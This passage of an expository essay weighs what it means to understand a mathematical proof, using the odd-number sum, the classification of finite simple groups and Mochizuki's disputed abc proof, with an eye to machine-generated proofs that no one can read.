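# The Limits of Human Understanding in Mathematics, and Whether AI Proofs Exceed Them

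## What is the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why?

Someone who works through a proof usually learns that a theorem is true and also sees, more or less, why it has to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* traces the distinction between knowing that and understanding why to Aristotle. For a long time it had few practical consequences, because the only way to be sure of a hard theorem was to follow an argument for it or to trust someone who had. Computers changed that. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check a long list of cases. Fifty years later, AI systems began to produce proofs faster than anyone could read them. How much mathematics people can still understand, and whether it matters if they cannot, depends partly on what understanding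 is.

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, while a conjecture is one that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Proofs start from axioms, which mathematicians agree to assume, and from theorems already proved. A written proof, the kind found in journals and textbooks, is an argument for human readers that leaves routine steps for them to fill in. Before a journal publishes a proof, its editors send it to referees, other specialists who read it and look for mistakes.

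In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. People and AI systems can write such proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks them. A formal proof can be much longer than an ordinary written one, even for a trivial fact. A group is, roughly, a set with a rule for combining its members, such as the whole numbers (positive, negative and zero) under addition. Its neutral element is the member that changes nothing, as 0 does in addition. No group has two neutral elements. If e and f were both neutral, combining them would give e, because f changes nothing, and also f, because e changes nothing, so e = f. The philosopher Yehuda Rav, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, estimated that the formal version of this one-line argument takes about 30 lines. Many mathematicians believe that any sound written proof could be made formal, and the group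 who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki thought that this would require only great patience.

### One theorem, two proofs

Add up the odd numbers in order and the running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, always a square. The theorem is that the first n odd numbers sum to n²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

The standard proof is by induction, a method for proving a statement about every whole number. The textbook *Counting Rocks! An Introduction to Combinatorics* (2021) uses the usual image of a row of dominoes before working through this same theorem. If the first domino falls and each one knocks over the next, they all fall. Here the first domino is the case n = 1, which holds because 1 = 1². Now suppose the formula holds for some number k, so that the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and adding it gives k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)². So the formula holds for k + 1 too, and therefore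 for every n.

Nobody who follows the induction can reasonably doubt the result. But the proof starts with n² as a formula to confirm, and the algebra doesn't show how anyone thought of it or what odd numbers have to do with squares. *The two-sided approximation and counting method* (2022) criticizes this induction because it does not answer why, which a good proof should.

Now build a square out of tiles, one layer at a time. Each digit below marks the layer to which a tile belongs.

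```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

A square of side k grows to side k + 1 when we add one tile at the end of each of its k rows, one at the end of each of its k columns, and one in the empty corner, which makes 2k + 1 new tiles. If we start with a single tile, the layers therefore contain 1, 3, 5, 7 tiles and so on through the odd numbers, and the first n layers fill a square of side n.

The picture may contain no reasoning that the induction lacks, since both rest on the fact that k² is 2k + 1 less than the next square. Philosophers disagree about whether such a picture is a proof. According to *Visual thinking and simplicity in proof* (2018), some hold that a diagram of this kind encodes an induction and so is a legitimate proof, while others hold that it suggests an induction and that only the induction counts as the proof. If the logic is nearly the same, the gain in understanding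 must lie in what a reader can do afterwards. For example, *The two-sided approximation and counting method* sets the sum of the even numbers, 2 + 4 + … + 2n, as an exercise. A reader who has understood the picture can start with a strip of two tiles, add borders of 4, 6, 8 and so on, and end with a rectangle n tiles by n + 1, so the sum is n(n + 1). A reader who has only checked the induction has to guess this formula before proving it by induction.

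*Mathematical Reality Capture* (2026) gives a third proof, in which the first n odd numbers are written in increasing order and, underneath, in decreasing order. Each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so the two rows total 2n² and each row totals n². This method works for any evenly spaced list and doesn't involve growing squares. So even a theorem this simple may have no single "why".

### What philosophers mean by understanding a proof

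Henri Poincaré observed in 1908 that most people who check a demonstration still want to know why its steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Hamami and Morris (2024) start from that remark in *Understanding in mathematics* and argue that a person understands a proof if and only if she has been able to rationally reconstruct its plan. They describe a plan as a tree of intentions. Its root is the intention to prove the theorem, which branches into smaller and smaller goals, ending in single inferences that a person can carry out directly. For example, to prove that a relation is an equivalence relation (one that behaves like "is the same size as"), the prover sets out to show that everything bears the relation to itself, that if a bears it to b then b bears it to a, and that if a bears it to b and b bears it to c then a bears it to c. She then infers the conclusion.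 Understanding the proof requires recovering this tree and reproducing for oneself the reasoning that broke each goal into smaller ones.

On a natural reading, a student can meet this standard for the induction above and still have no idea why the odd numbers add up to squares. The plan has two branches, the first case and the step from k to k + 1, and the reason for choosing it is that induction is the obvious thing to try on a statement about all whole numbers. This is consistent with Hamami and Morris's view that understanding a proof is usually a precondition for understanding why a theorem is true, and a means to it. But their account then covers only part of what people want.

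The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) gives a broader account in *Mathematical Understanding*, arguing that to understand a piece of mathematics is to have certain abilities, such as justifying each inference, finding the proof and others like it, and recognising when a method applies. His evidence is largely how people talk about understanding. For example, a teacher who is asked what she means by saying that a student understands complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve.

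Avigad's own pair of proofs concerns something Diophantus noticed in antiquity. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens. School algebra proves it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying out, but Avigad thinks the result remains mysterious even after this check. The second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1, and assigns to each a "norm", a² + b². A short calculation shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since the sums of two squares are exactly the norms, the theorem follows. This proof requires more background, and a reader without it may well prefer the algebra. A reader who has it learns to extend the whole numbers and use the symmetries of the larger system, a method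 Avigad calls fundamental to number theory today. Learning such methods would explain why mathematicians keep publishing new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts.

A third group of philosophers ties understanding to explanation, and explanation to unification. Philip Kitcher proposed in 1981 that a theory explains more when it derives many results from few patterns of argument. One counterexample comes from a branch of geometry where mathematicians can prove a statement for the ordinary real numbers, using methods specific to them, and then extend it to a whole family of similar number systems by a general transfer theorem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found that mathematicians do not regard such proofs as explanatory, even though the method is economical. Mark Steiner's older test says that a proof explains when it depends on a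 property that singles out some object in the theorem. This test has trouble with the odd numbers, because the tile proof and the induction proof depend on the same property.

In *Varieties of mathematical understanding*, the philosopher Jessica Carter treats understanding as a relation between an idealised agent and a chosen part of mathematics, usually with some further aim such as finding new results. She lists unification, abstraction, visualisation and mechanisms among the qualities people associate with understanding, but does not pick one. Aarhus University's *New journal article by Jessica Carter* includes the abstract of her 2024 article, in which she grants that the various accounts may seem incompatible but points to themes they share, including relations and unification.

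Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of emphasis. Avigad can accept everything Hamami and Morris say about plans and treat grasping a plan as one ability among many. Two differences are more substantial. The first is whether explanation depends on the reader. Steiner looked for it in the proof itself, whereas D'Alessandro and Lehet (2022), in *Mathematical Explanation and Understanding*, hold that a piece of mathematics is explanatory exactly when it produces the right kind of understanding. The second is over who or what can understand. Avigad sets aside how a mind or machine implements an ability, and so allows that students, algorithms, neural networks and whole communities might have it. Hamami and Morris borrow from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan, and regard a written proof as the report of choices that somebody made for reasons. It is not obvious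 whether a proof that a machine found by search has a plan in this sense. The mathematician Michael Harris, writing in Boston Review, suspects that people's views on whether AI mathematicians understand anything may depend on which philosopher they favour.

### Thurston's measure of success

Mathematicians more often quote William Thurston, a Fields medallist who worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he objected to the idea that his profession exists to produce theorems. In his view, mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. He compared counting theorems to the mistake of a beginner who prints out the first 10,000 primes, then finds that she didn't want a list of answers.

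Part of Thurston's case comes from his own early career, when he proved a string of striking results about foliations (loosely, ways of dividing a space into layers). Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and advising others to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought open questions remained, and he blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and his own belief that colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted personal understanding (and credit for theorems). In his next subject he mailed informal notes to about 1,200 people. One man's recollection is weak evidence on its own for why a field emptied, but this is a first-hand account of correct theorems leaving a subject with fewer people who understood it.

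Thurston also thought that understanding varies from person to person. He listed seven ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a tangent, a speed, and the best straight-line approximation to a curve, and said that the differences between them begin to disappear once someone translates them into formal definitions. Parts of his best-known proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while for other parts it was the reverse.

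Thurston was defending his own proofs in the essay, and he insisted that careful proofs matter, though people often quote it as a manifesto for intuition over rigour. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recounts, he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics, and Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor have since complained that writers drop that context. Jaffe and Quinn, in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, thought he had still avoided the main issue, which for them was being honest about what a publication establishes and eventually putting a proof in the written record. Thurston's example of Fermat's Last Theorem lends their worry some support. He noted that experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof because of its high-level ideas, long before they could check the details. The experts were right about the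 ideas, but the details contained a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994.

### Belief as a social process

In 1979, fifteen years before Thurston's essay, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the project of formally proving computer programs correct in their paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read its proof, criticised it, taken it apart, generalised it and used it elsewhere, not because a formal derivation exists. Proofs of programs, they argued, would never earn the same trust, because they are long and dull and nobody does any of this with them.

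Two of the three, DeMillo and Lipton, have now applied the argument to AI. Their paper *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) responds to OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 machine-written manuscripts, 162 of which the company said the proof assistant Lean had verified. They call the release pollution. They argue that attention is finite and that an unreadable proof "fails to function as a proof at all", because a checker's verdict conveys a single bit of information, verified or not.

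DeMillo and Lipton's 1979 argument is persuasive about how theorems have usually earned belief, but it does not follow that no other route to belief exists. If a checker is reliable, its verdict is enough to justify believing a theorem. Their doubts about whether checkers are reliable are serious, but they are a separate matter. Their stronger point is about how proofs are used, since a graduate student cannot take a technique from an argument she cannot read. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) reach a similar conclusion more calmly. They contend that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians need from it, and that generating correct proofs is therefore not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They concede that many who regard formal proof as the standard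 of correctness would agree with the last claim.

### Four degrees of understanding

Proofs differ in how much of the argument people have followed and how much they have handed to a machine. A certified proof is one that a proof checker has accepted, whether or not any person has followed it. With that term, most cases fall under one of four headings:

- Followed whole: one person has read the entire proof and can account for every step. The odd-number sum belongs here.
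- Followed in parts: several people have each mastered a portion, and between them they cover the proof, but none of them commands all of it.
- Certified, with the strategy understood: a checker has accepted the proof, and people can explain its main goals and why the argument pursues them, while leaving the individual inferences to the machine.
- Certified, with the strategy not understood: a checker has accepted the proof, and nobody can explain why the argument goes the way it does.

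The line between having a checked proof and understanding it is blurry, since someone might be able to recite a proof's plan and still be unable to use its ideas on a similar problem. People can come to understand an argument that at first only a machine had checked, and they can also lose their understanding of an argument. Thurston thought that by 1994 few mathematicians understood anything close to what had been known about foliations when he was working on them.

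## Can a theorem be accepted when no one person has read its whole proof?

In practice, mathematicians do accept theorems whose whole proofs no one person has read. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic pieces of symmetry. Many mathematicians cite it in their own work. Ronald Solomon, who studied the proof for his entire career, told Scientific American (2015), "I don't know that anyone has read everything."

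### The theorem

A group has a combining rule and a neutral element. Combining two members must also always give another member, every member must have an inverse that undoes it, and the way we bracket a longer combination must make no difference. The whole numbers do not form a group under subtraction, because (5 − 3) − 1 is 1 while 5 − (3 − 1) is 3. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same do form a group, if combining two rotations means doing one after the other.

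Many groups break down into smaller ones. The cube's 24 turns include a smaller group of four: doing nothing, and the half-turns about the three axes that join the centres of opposite faces. If you turn the cube in any of the 24 ways, do one of these four, then undo the first turn, the combined effect is again one of the four. A smaller group with this property is called a normal subgroup, and mathematicians can use it to split the larger group into two pieces. A simple group cannot be split this way, because its only normal subgroups are itself and the neutral element alone. Repeated splitting breaks the group of 24 turns into four simple groups, three with two members and one with three (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24).

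A finite group splits into the same pieces however the splitting is done, much as a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Unlike primes, the same pieces can form many different groups. Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018), points out that there are billions of groups with 1,024 members, and all of them split into ten copies of the two-member group.

The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of these types:

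- Cyclic groups with a prime number of members, such as the five turns of a regular pentagon.
- Alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of n objects that an even number of swaps can produce, where n is at least 5.
- Groups of Lie type, which come in several infinite families. A typical one consists of matrices (square grids of numbers) whose entries come from a finite number system.
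- The 26 sporadic groups, which fit into no infinite family.

Émile Mathieu found five of the sporadic groups in the nineteenth century, and other mathematicians found the remaining 21 between 1965 and 1975. The smallest has 7,920 members. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³.

### How more than a hundred people divided the proof

Most of the work is showing that the list is complete. Group theorists supposed that some finite simple group is not on it and took G to be the smallest such group. Every simple group smaller than G is then on the list, so the smaller groups inside G break down into known pieces. They then worked towards a contradiction by showing that G is on the list. Solomon (2017), in *All About the CFSG*, pictured the proof as a document that introduces G on line 1 and identifies it on line 1,000,000, with everything in between still to fill in.

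In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson took 255 pages to prove that every finite simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of members. Any such group G therefore contains a member that undoes itself, as a half-turn does when repeated. The members of G that give the same result whether they are combined with it on the left or the right form a smaller group, and researchers could try to identify G from this smaller group. Solomon sorts the cases that follow into four types, according to whether G resembles small or large matrices and whether their entries come from a number system with an odd or an even number of elements.

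In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University presented a 16-step plan for finishing the classification of finite simple groups. People who were there told Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics* (2026), that the plan looked good but completely unrealistic. But it split the remaining work into cases, so a young researcher could work on one without mastering the rest. Gorenstein also handed out tasks and kept track of progress, and within about four years many in the field felt that the work was nearly finished.

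The finished proof of the classification of finite simple groups is usually estimated at 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages, in about 500 articles by more than 100 authors, nearly all written between 1950 and the early 1980s. In 1980, Gorenstein estimated 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 300 to 500 papers. The philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), take the vagueness of his figures as a sign of how far even he was from mastering the whole proof, and he was probably better placed to do so than anyone.

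### Trust between people who knew each other

The proof depended on personal contact as well as on the articles. In her history of the project, *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, Steingart (2012) found that techniques spread mostly through conversation and close teaching relationships. In her account, the printed proofs were a kind of shorthand for arguments that group theorists had already settled in person. Many of the central figures spent 1960–61 together in Chicago at a special year on group theory, and outsiders later found it hard to contribute. Remmert and Waldecker found many relevant Soviet publications from the period, but hardly any evidence that authors on either side of the Iron Curtain referred to work on the other.

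Mathematicians also relied on personal trust in place of some of the reading. Paul Fong, who wrote a commentary on a 260-page paper by Jonathan Alperin, Richard Brauer and Gorenstein, admitted that he had neither read nor followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and when an interviewer asked him about it in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Walter was notorious for small mistakes. According to Steingart, the community tolerated such "local errors", which experts could repair by known methods without changing the result.

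Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof "fixable" if all its errors are of this kind. They point out that nobody could fix the whole classification alone, so its fixability depends on a community able to do so. A proof could therefore stop being fixable if the people who knew how to repair it died, even though its text had not changed.

### The missing case

In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Michael Aschbacher, one of the main contributors to the proof, dated the end of the project to the summer of 1980. As far as he could reconstruct events, Solomon had supplied the last piece. He noted that at least a thousand pages had yet to appear in print. Gorenstein, in a 1982 book, gave the date as February 1981, having written August 1980 in an earlier draft. Two of the people who knew the project best were therefore unsure when it had finished, and the proof was in fact still incomplete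 at the time.

The unfinished part was the quasithin case. Quasithin groups are, roughly, those that resemble groups of small matrices over a number system with an even number of elements. Solomon has described small groups as a recurring difficulty throughout the proof, because methods that work smoothly on large groups often fail on them. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on the case, but he never published it and it turned out to be incomplete. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved the case in two volumes, published in 2004, that total more than 1,000 pages.

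So the proof of an announced theorem had a gap for over twenty years. Filling it revealed no new simple group, and the 1981 list has not changed. But Habgood-Coote and Tanswell find it difficult to call a missing thousand pages anything other than a major error. They conclude that group theorists around 1980 may have been justified in believing that the proof contained no serious error, but could not have known it.

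Gorenstein defended those group theorists' confidence by arguing that so many people had worked on simple groups, from such different angles, that every significant possibility must have come into view. We reason the same way when we conclude that no war has broken out because we would have heard about it. This reasoning works only if somebody is looking and would report what they found. Once people believed that the quasithin case was done, they probably had little reason to look there. Mathematicians also have no systematic way of publishing errors, and a reader who finds one usually writes to the author, so someone outside the field could go years without hearing of a problem.

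At least one leading contributor, Thompson, seems to have doubted that a missed group would be found. Solomon told an interviewer in 1982 that David Goldschmidt had asked Thompson to imagine that he had died and that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found the one simple group that everyone had missed. Asked whether he would ever find it, Thompson said, "Absolutely not. No chance."

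In the community's defence, specialists did notice the gap, and Aschbacher, who had declared the work complete, spent years helping to close it. The community had been right to believe that the theorem was true, but wrong to believe that its proof was finished. This is only one case, and a theorem accepted on an incomplete proof may not always turn out to be true.

### Rewriting the proof while its experts are alive

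Gorenstein also warned in 1983 that without a coherent account, the proof could become "lost to the living world of mathematics". Steingart calls this "uninvention", a term that Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had used about nuclear weapons. The papers would still exist, but nobody outside a shrinking group would know how to find them or fit them together.

By 1982 Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had recruited Solomon to help write a second-generation proof, a series of books with one line of argument. They estimated that it would need 3,000 to 4,000 pages. They had to avoid circular reasoning, which is hard because researchers have used the classification to prove many other results. Solomon gives the example of a fact about finite groups that would be very helpful in one of the remaining cases. He has no doubt that it is true, because it follows from the classification, but he cannot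 use it until somebody proves it without the classification.

The first volume of *The classification of the finite simple groups*, by Gorenstein, Lyons and colleagues (1994), appeared two years after Gorenstein's death. The sixth followed in 2005 and the seventh in 2018, when Solomon expected twelve volumes in all and hoped to finish by 2023. The ninth and tenth had appeared by 2023, with Inna Capdeboscq as a co-author, but in 2026 they are still the latest and the series is unfinished. Solomon thought the timetable depended most on the groups one size up from quasithin. Even the complete series would not contain everything the proof needs, because it relies on a list of background results and takes the quasithin case from Aschbacher and Smith.

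Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest that the rewriting may have taken so long because it involves repairing serious errors. They offer no evidence of this, and there are more ordinary explanations, including the death of the project's leader and a shortage of recruits. Solomon said in 2017 that he and Lyons, the two people reading most closely, were still finding small gaps. It is mildly reassuring that they had found nothing worse.

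The shortage of recruits may be the larger problem. According to Scientific American, many younger mathematicians regard the theorem as done and want to work on something new. In 2015 the magazine suggested that Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon might be the only people alive who understood the proof. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Aschbacher is now 82, Lyons 81 and Solomon 77, and Alperin died in 2025. Capdeboscq, who was 44 when the magazine interviewed her, is one of the few younger researchers who have studied the proof in depth.

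Some group theorists are also trying to reach the same result in other ways. Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth have been working on a new approach to the even half of the problem, including the quasithin case. Aschbacher and collaborators are trying to classify related objects called fusion systems. Solomon thinks this would give further evidence that the list is right. A different approach could reveal mistakes that a careful rewriting of the original proof would carry over, although some of the same people are working on both.

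### Geometric Langlands

A more recent very long proof comes from the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking number theory with other parts of mathematics. In the geometric version, mathematicians build two large collections of objects from a smooth curve, using methods that seem to have little in common. The conjecture is that the two collections match, so that a question about one becomes a question about the other.

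In 2024 nine mathematicians led by Dennis Gaitsgory and Sam Raskin released a proof in five papers totaling more than 800 pages. That is a small fraction of the classification's length, but the papers build on decades of earlier work, including a two-volume treatise on the kind of geometry involved by Gaitsgory and Nick Rozenblyum, another of the nine. Few people had the background to read the papers when they appeared. Gaitsgory still won a Breakthrough Prize within a year, partly for the proof, though probably few people outside the team had checked every page by then.

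Acceptance presumably rested on the authors' record and on other specialists' familiarity with the strategy, which Gaitsgory had outlined for a special case in 2013. This kind of trust is only possible when specialists broadly agree, which they do not in the dispute over the abc conjecture. Gaitsgory and Raskin are authors of all five papers, so two living people can plausibly answer for the whole argument. Nobody has been in that position with the classification since Gorenstein, and even he could not follow Walter's paper.

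### Does a community understand what none of its members does?

Different mathematicians can vouch for different things about the classification. Someone who wrote one article can vouch for that article, provided that the results it cites are correct. Solomon and his co-authors, who published a 350-page outline in 2011, can say how the parts fit together, but Solomon claims only to understand the proof, not to have checked every line. Other group theorists can say they have heard of no missing group and no fatal error. Mathematicians in other fields can say that the experts agree, and Solomon complains that most people now treat the theorem as a black box.

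Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think that these partial kinds of knowledge can add up. We say that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle, although one employee knows the software, another knows the fuel, and nobody knows everything. In the same way, they argue, the community of group theorists knew the proof in 2004, because its members knew the parts and a few of them knew how the parts connected. They say that anyone who thinks a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a human mathematician can read and check it, can drop the requirement, let a community meet it, or deny that anyone has proved the classification. They favour the second option. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard is closer to the third, and has complained that the proof available to non-experts still relies on papers that cite papers that never appeared.

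Collective knowledge is a reasonable idea, but it does not justify the common view that the theorem is understood because somebody once understood each part. Even if every author in 1981 had understood every page he or she had written, the theorem would still have lacked a proof, because the quasithin case was unfinished. So a community also needs somebody who knows that all the parts are there, and Gorenstein, who was best placed to know, was wrong.

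A NASA engineer who forgets how the fuel works can ask a colleague, but a group theorist can't ask one who has died. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell admit in a footnote that by 2004 there may have been parts of the proof that no living group theorist understood, in which case they would count the dead as members of the community. This seems to give up most of what made the claim that the community understands the proof attractive. Dead members can't repair an error, teach a student or explain a step. If understanding consists largely of such abilities, as Avigad holds, the community's understanding of the classification has probably been shrinking for decades, even though its confidence in the theorem has grown.

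It is also doubtful that understanding why a theorem is true adds up in this way. A hundred people can each know why their own case produces the groups it does without anyone being able to explain why there are exactly 26 exceptions. Solomon himself expresses a wish that "there is some deeper understanding still out there".

This history bears on a claim that some mathematicians now make about AI. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, writes that for three centuries, apart from a handful of contested exceptions, a human mathematician understood whatever mathematics certified. If this means that one person understood each whole proof, the classification is a very large exception, and mathematicians in many fields rely on it. The claim is easier to defend for individual pages. People wrote the 10,000 to 15,000 pages of the classification, and as far as anyone knows, each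 page once had an author who could explain it.

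## What happens when almost nobody can follow a new theory?

Many mathematicians contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, and nobody read the whole proof. Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist at Kyoto University, wrote his claimed proof of the abc conjecture alone and posted it on his website in 2012. He says that he understands all of it, but only a few other people say the same. Fourteen years later, most number theorists still regard the conjecture as open, while a small group regards it as proved.

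### The abc conjecture

The conjecture is about sums a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of such a triple is the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 5 + 16 = 21 the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the radical is 210, much larger than 21. The radical is larger than c in most triples, but in 1 + 8 = 9 the only primes are 2 and 3, because 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3², so the radical is only 6.

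There are infinitely many triples of the second kind. Every power of 9 gives one: 1 + 80 = 81 has radical 30, and 1 + 728 = 729 has radical 546. David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé conjectured in 1985 that c can only rarely exceed the radical by much. Choose any exponent k greater than 1, however close to 1. The abc conjecture is that only finitely many triples satisfy

c > rad(abc)ᵏ

The triple 1 + 8 = 9 is one of these exceptions when k = 1.2, since 6 to the power 1.2 is about 8.6, but not when k = 1.25, since 6 to the power 1.25 is about 9.4. In the most extreme triple anyone has found, 2 + 6,436,341 = 6,436,343, the radical is 15,042 and c is about 15,042 to the power 1.63.

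The abc conjecture limits how addition and multiplication can interact. If a and b are both built from high powers of small primes, their sum c usually cannot be. Many equations, including Fermat's xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, have solutions only if this kind of coincidence occurs. The radical of the triple xⁿ, yⁿ, zⁿ is at most xyz, which is less than z³. If c were always less than the square of the radical, as it is in every known triple, then zⁿ would be less than z⁶, so n could be at most 5. Mathematicians had proved the cases n = 3, 4 and 5 by 1825, so this would give a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof needs a version of abc with a definite bound, because the usual version would still allow a finite number of exceptions.

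### Two copies of the whole numbers

Mochizuki's proof fills four papers, about 600 pages in total, and relies on many of his earlier papers. He called the new theory inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Its basic objects, such as Hodge theatres, prime-strips and the log-theta-lattice, were unfamiliar even to specialists.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the idea. Squaring preserves multiplication, since 3² × 5² = 15², but not addition, since 3² + 5² is 34 and 8² is 64. The same is true of any higher power N. Mochizuki takes two copies of the whole numbers, A and B, and glues each number in B to its Nth power in A. If N = 2, then 3 in B is glued to 9 in A. The two copies then share the same multiplication but not the same addition.

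Measure the size of a number by its logarithm. Something of size h in B is glued to something of size N × h in A. Suppose that we could use only what the copies share to rebuild enough of the addition in both of them, and that this showed the two sizes to be equal, give or take an error E. Then N × h would be at most h + E, and so

h ≤ E / (N − 1)

This must fail for ordinary whole numbers, because they can be arbitrarily large. Mochizuki claims to have done it for certain quantities that belong to an elliptic curve, a curve given by a particular kind of cubic equation. Each triple a + b = c has its own elliptic curve, and a suitable bound on the size of that curve implies the abc conjecture. The allowed error depends mainly on the primes that divide a, b and c, which is why the radical appears in the bound.

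Mochizuki uses anabelian geometry to rebuild the missing addition. In this established field, mathematicians recover an object from the group of its symmetries. He was already well known for his work in the field, and at first many mathematicians assumed that the proof was sound and that they had to catch up. They held workshops in 2015 and 2016 to learn the theory. According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), a Phys.org news report, none of these led to an understanding of it, and Mochizuki would not attend.

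### The objection to Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt, who both work in neighbouring areas, went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki. Scholze won a Fields Medal that year. Their manuscript, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, says the argument breaks down at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, the inequality that compares the two sizes. According to the nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia that sides with the critics, abc would follow if the corollary were true.

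In the simplified picture, their objection is about how sizes are compared. Each copy has its own scale for measuring size, and comparing h with N × h requires putting both on one scale. If we match the scales in a way that respects the gluing, the factor N cancels and we learn only that a number equals itself. If we match them in the obvious way and ignore the gluing, we get N × h = h, which is false. A large enough error term would remove the contradiction, but it would have to cover the whole distance from h to N × h, which would make the bound worthless. Scholze later wrote in a review that at one point in the proof he could not tell which of the two quantities a certain object was supposed to be.

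Scholze and Stix reached this conclusion by simplifying the theory, treating copies of the same object as the same object. Mochizuki thinks this was their mistake. The glued object is an Nth power in A *and* an ordinary number in B, and his method has to use both descriptions at once. He argues that a reader who merges A and B loses the "and", and that the resulting contradiction is in the reader's theory instead of his. In 2021 he wrote a 65-page manuscript about this point, with the logical symbols for "and" and "or" in its title. In his first reply, *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, Mochizuki (2018) also complained that the two supported very strong claims with vague doubts instead of rigorous proofs.

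Mochizuki is right that identical copies can matter. Topologists make a sphere by gluing two identical discs along their edges, and with only one disc there would be no sphere. But Scholze and Stix can accept this and still ask how the two sizes end up on one scale. James Douglas Boyd interviewed Mochizuki at length and came to share their doubts. In the comments on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a post on the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit's blog, Boyd compares the theory to a faulty line of code whose left half runs on one computer and right half on another, so that no error message appears. In this analogy, Scholze and Stix ran the whole line on one computer. Mochizuki has denounced Boyd's account.

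Mochizuki's demand for a rigorous refutation also seems misplaced, because a referee who cannot see why a step follows does not have to prove that it doesn't.

### Publication and a third position

In April 2020 Kyoto University announced that the *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* had accepted the four papers, which appeared in 2021. Mochizuki works at the institute and is the journal's editor-in-chief, but the other editors said he took no part in the decision. Masaki Kashiwara, who led the team that examined the papers, told reporters that the new concepts had been hard to understand, according to The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs*.

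Publication changed few minds. According to Woit's *Latest on abc*, Scholze said his judgment was the same as in 2018, and Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had spent considerable effort over several years trying to verify the proof, saw little change in the community's opinion. In another post, *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, Woit described the remaining defenders as a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Reference works also disagree. Editors at *Mathematical Reviews* added a note to Mohamed Saïdi's review of the papers, pointing readers to Scholze's hostile review in a rival database.

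Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona disagrees with both sides. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he calls Mochizuki's proof incomplete. The proof compares and averages quantities across many versions of the same arithmetic, but Joshi thinks Mochizuki never properly showed that more than one distinct version exists. He credits Scholze and Stix with noticing this problem but thinks they were wrong to conclude that many versions cannot exist. He says his own papers construct these versions and complete the proof.

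Neither side has accepted this. According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze both strongly disagree with Joshi, and all the experts Woit asked doubted that Joshi had a proof. Woit hoped that Joshi would send the work to a reputable journal whose referees would either find a flaw in it or vouch for it. Joshi has complained that many arithmetic geometers have kept their distance. Some of them may have judged his papers on their merits, but it would also be rational to avoid the papers without reading them, given how much time others have lost on this subject.

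### A failure to understand, or a gap?

Errors in proofs are common, and mathematicians usually settle them quickly. DL, a commenter on Woit's blog who claims to have pointed out eight to ten serious errors in ten years, says the author usually believes for a day or two that DL has misunderstood, then agrees that there is a gap, spends a couple of months trying to repair it, and withdraws the claim if the repair fails. This account is anonymous, but it fits how Wiles dealt with the gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

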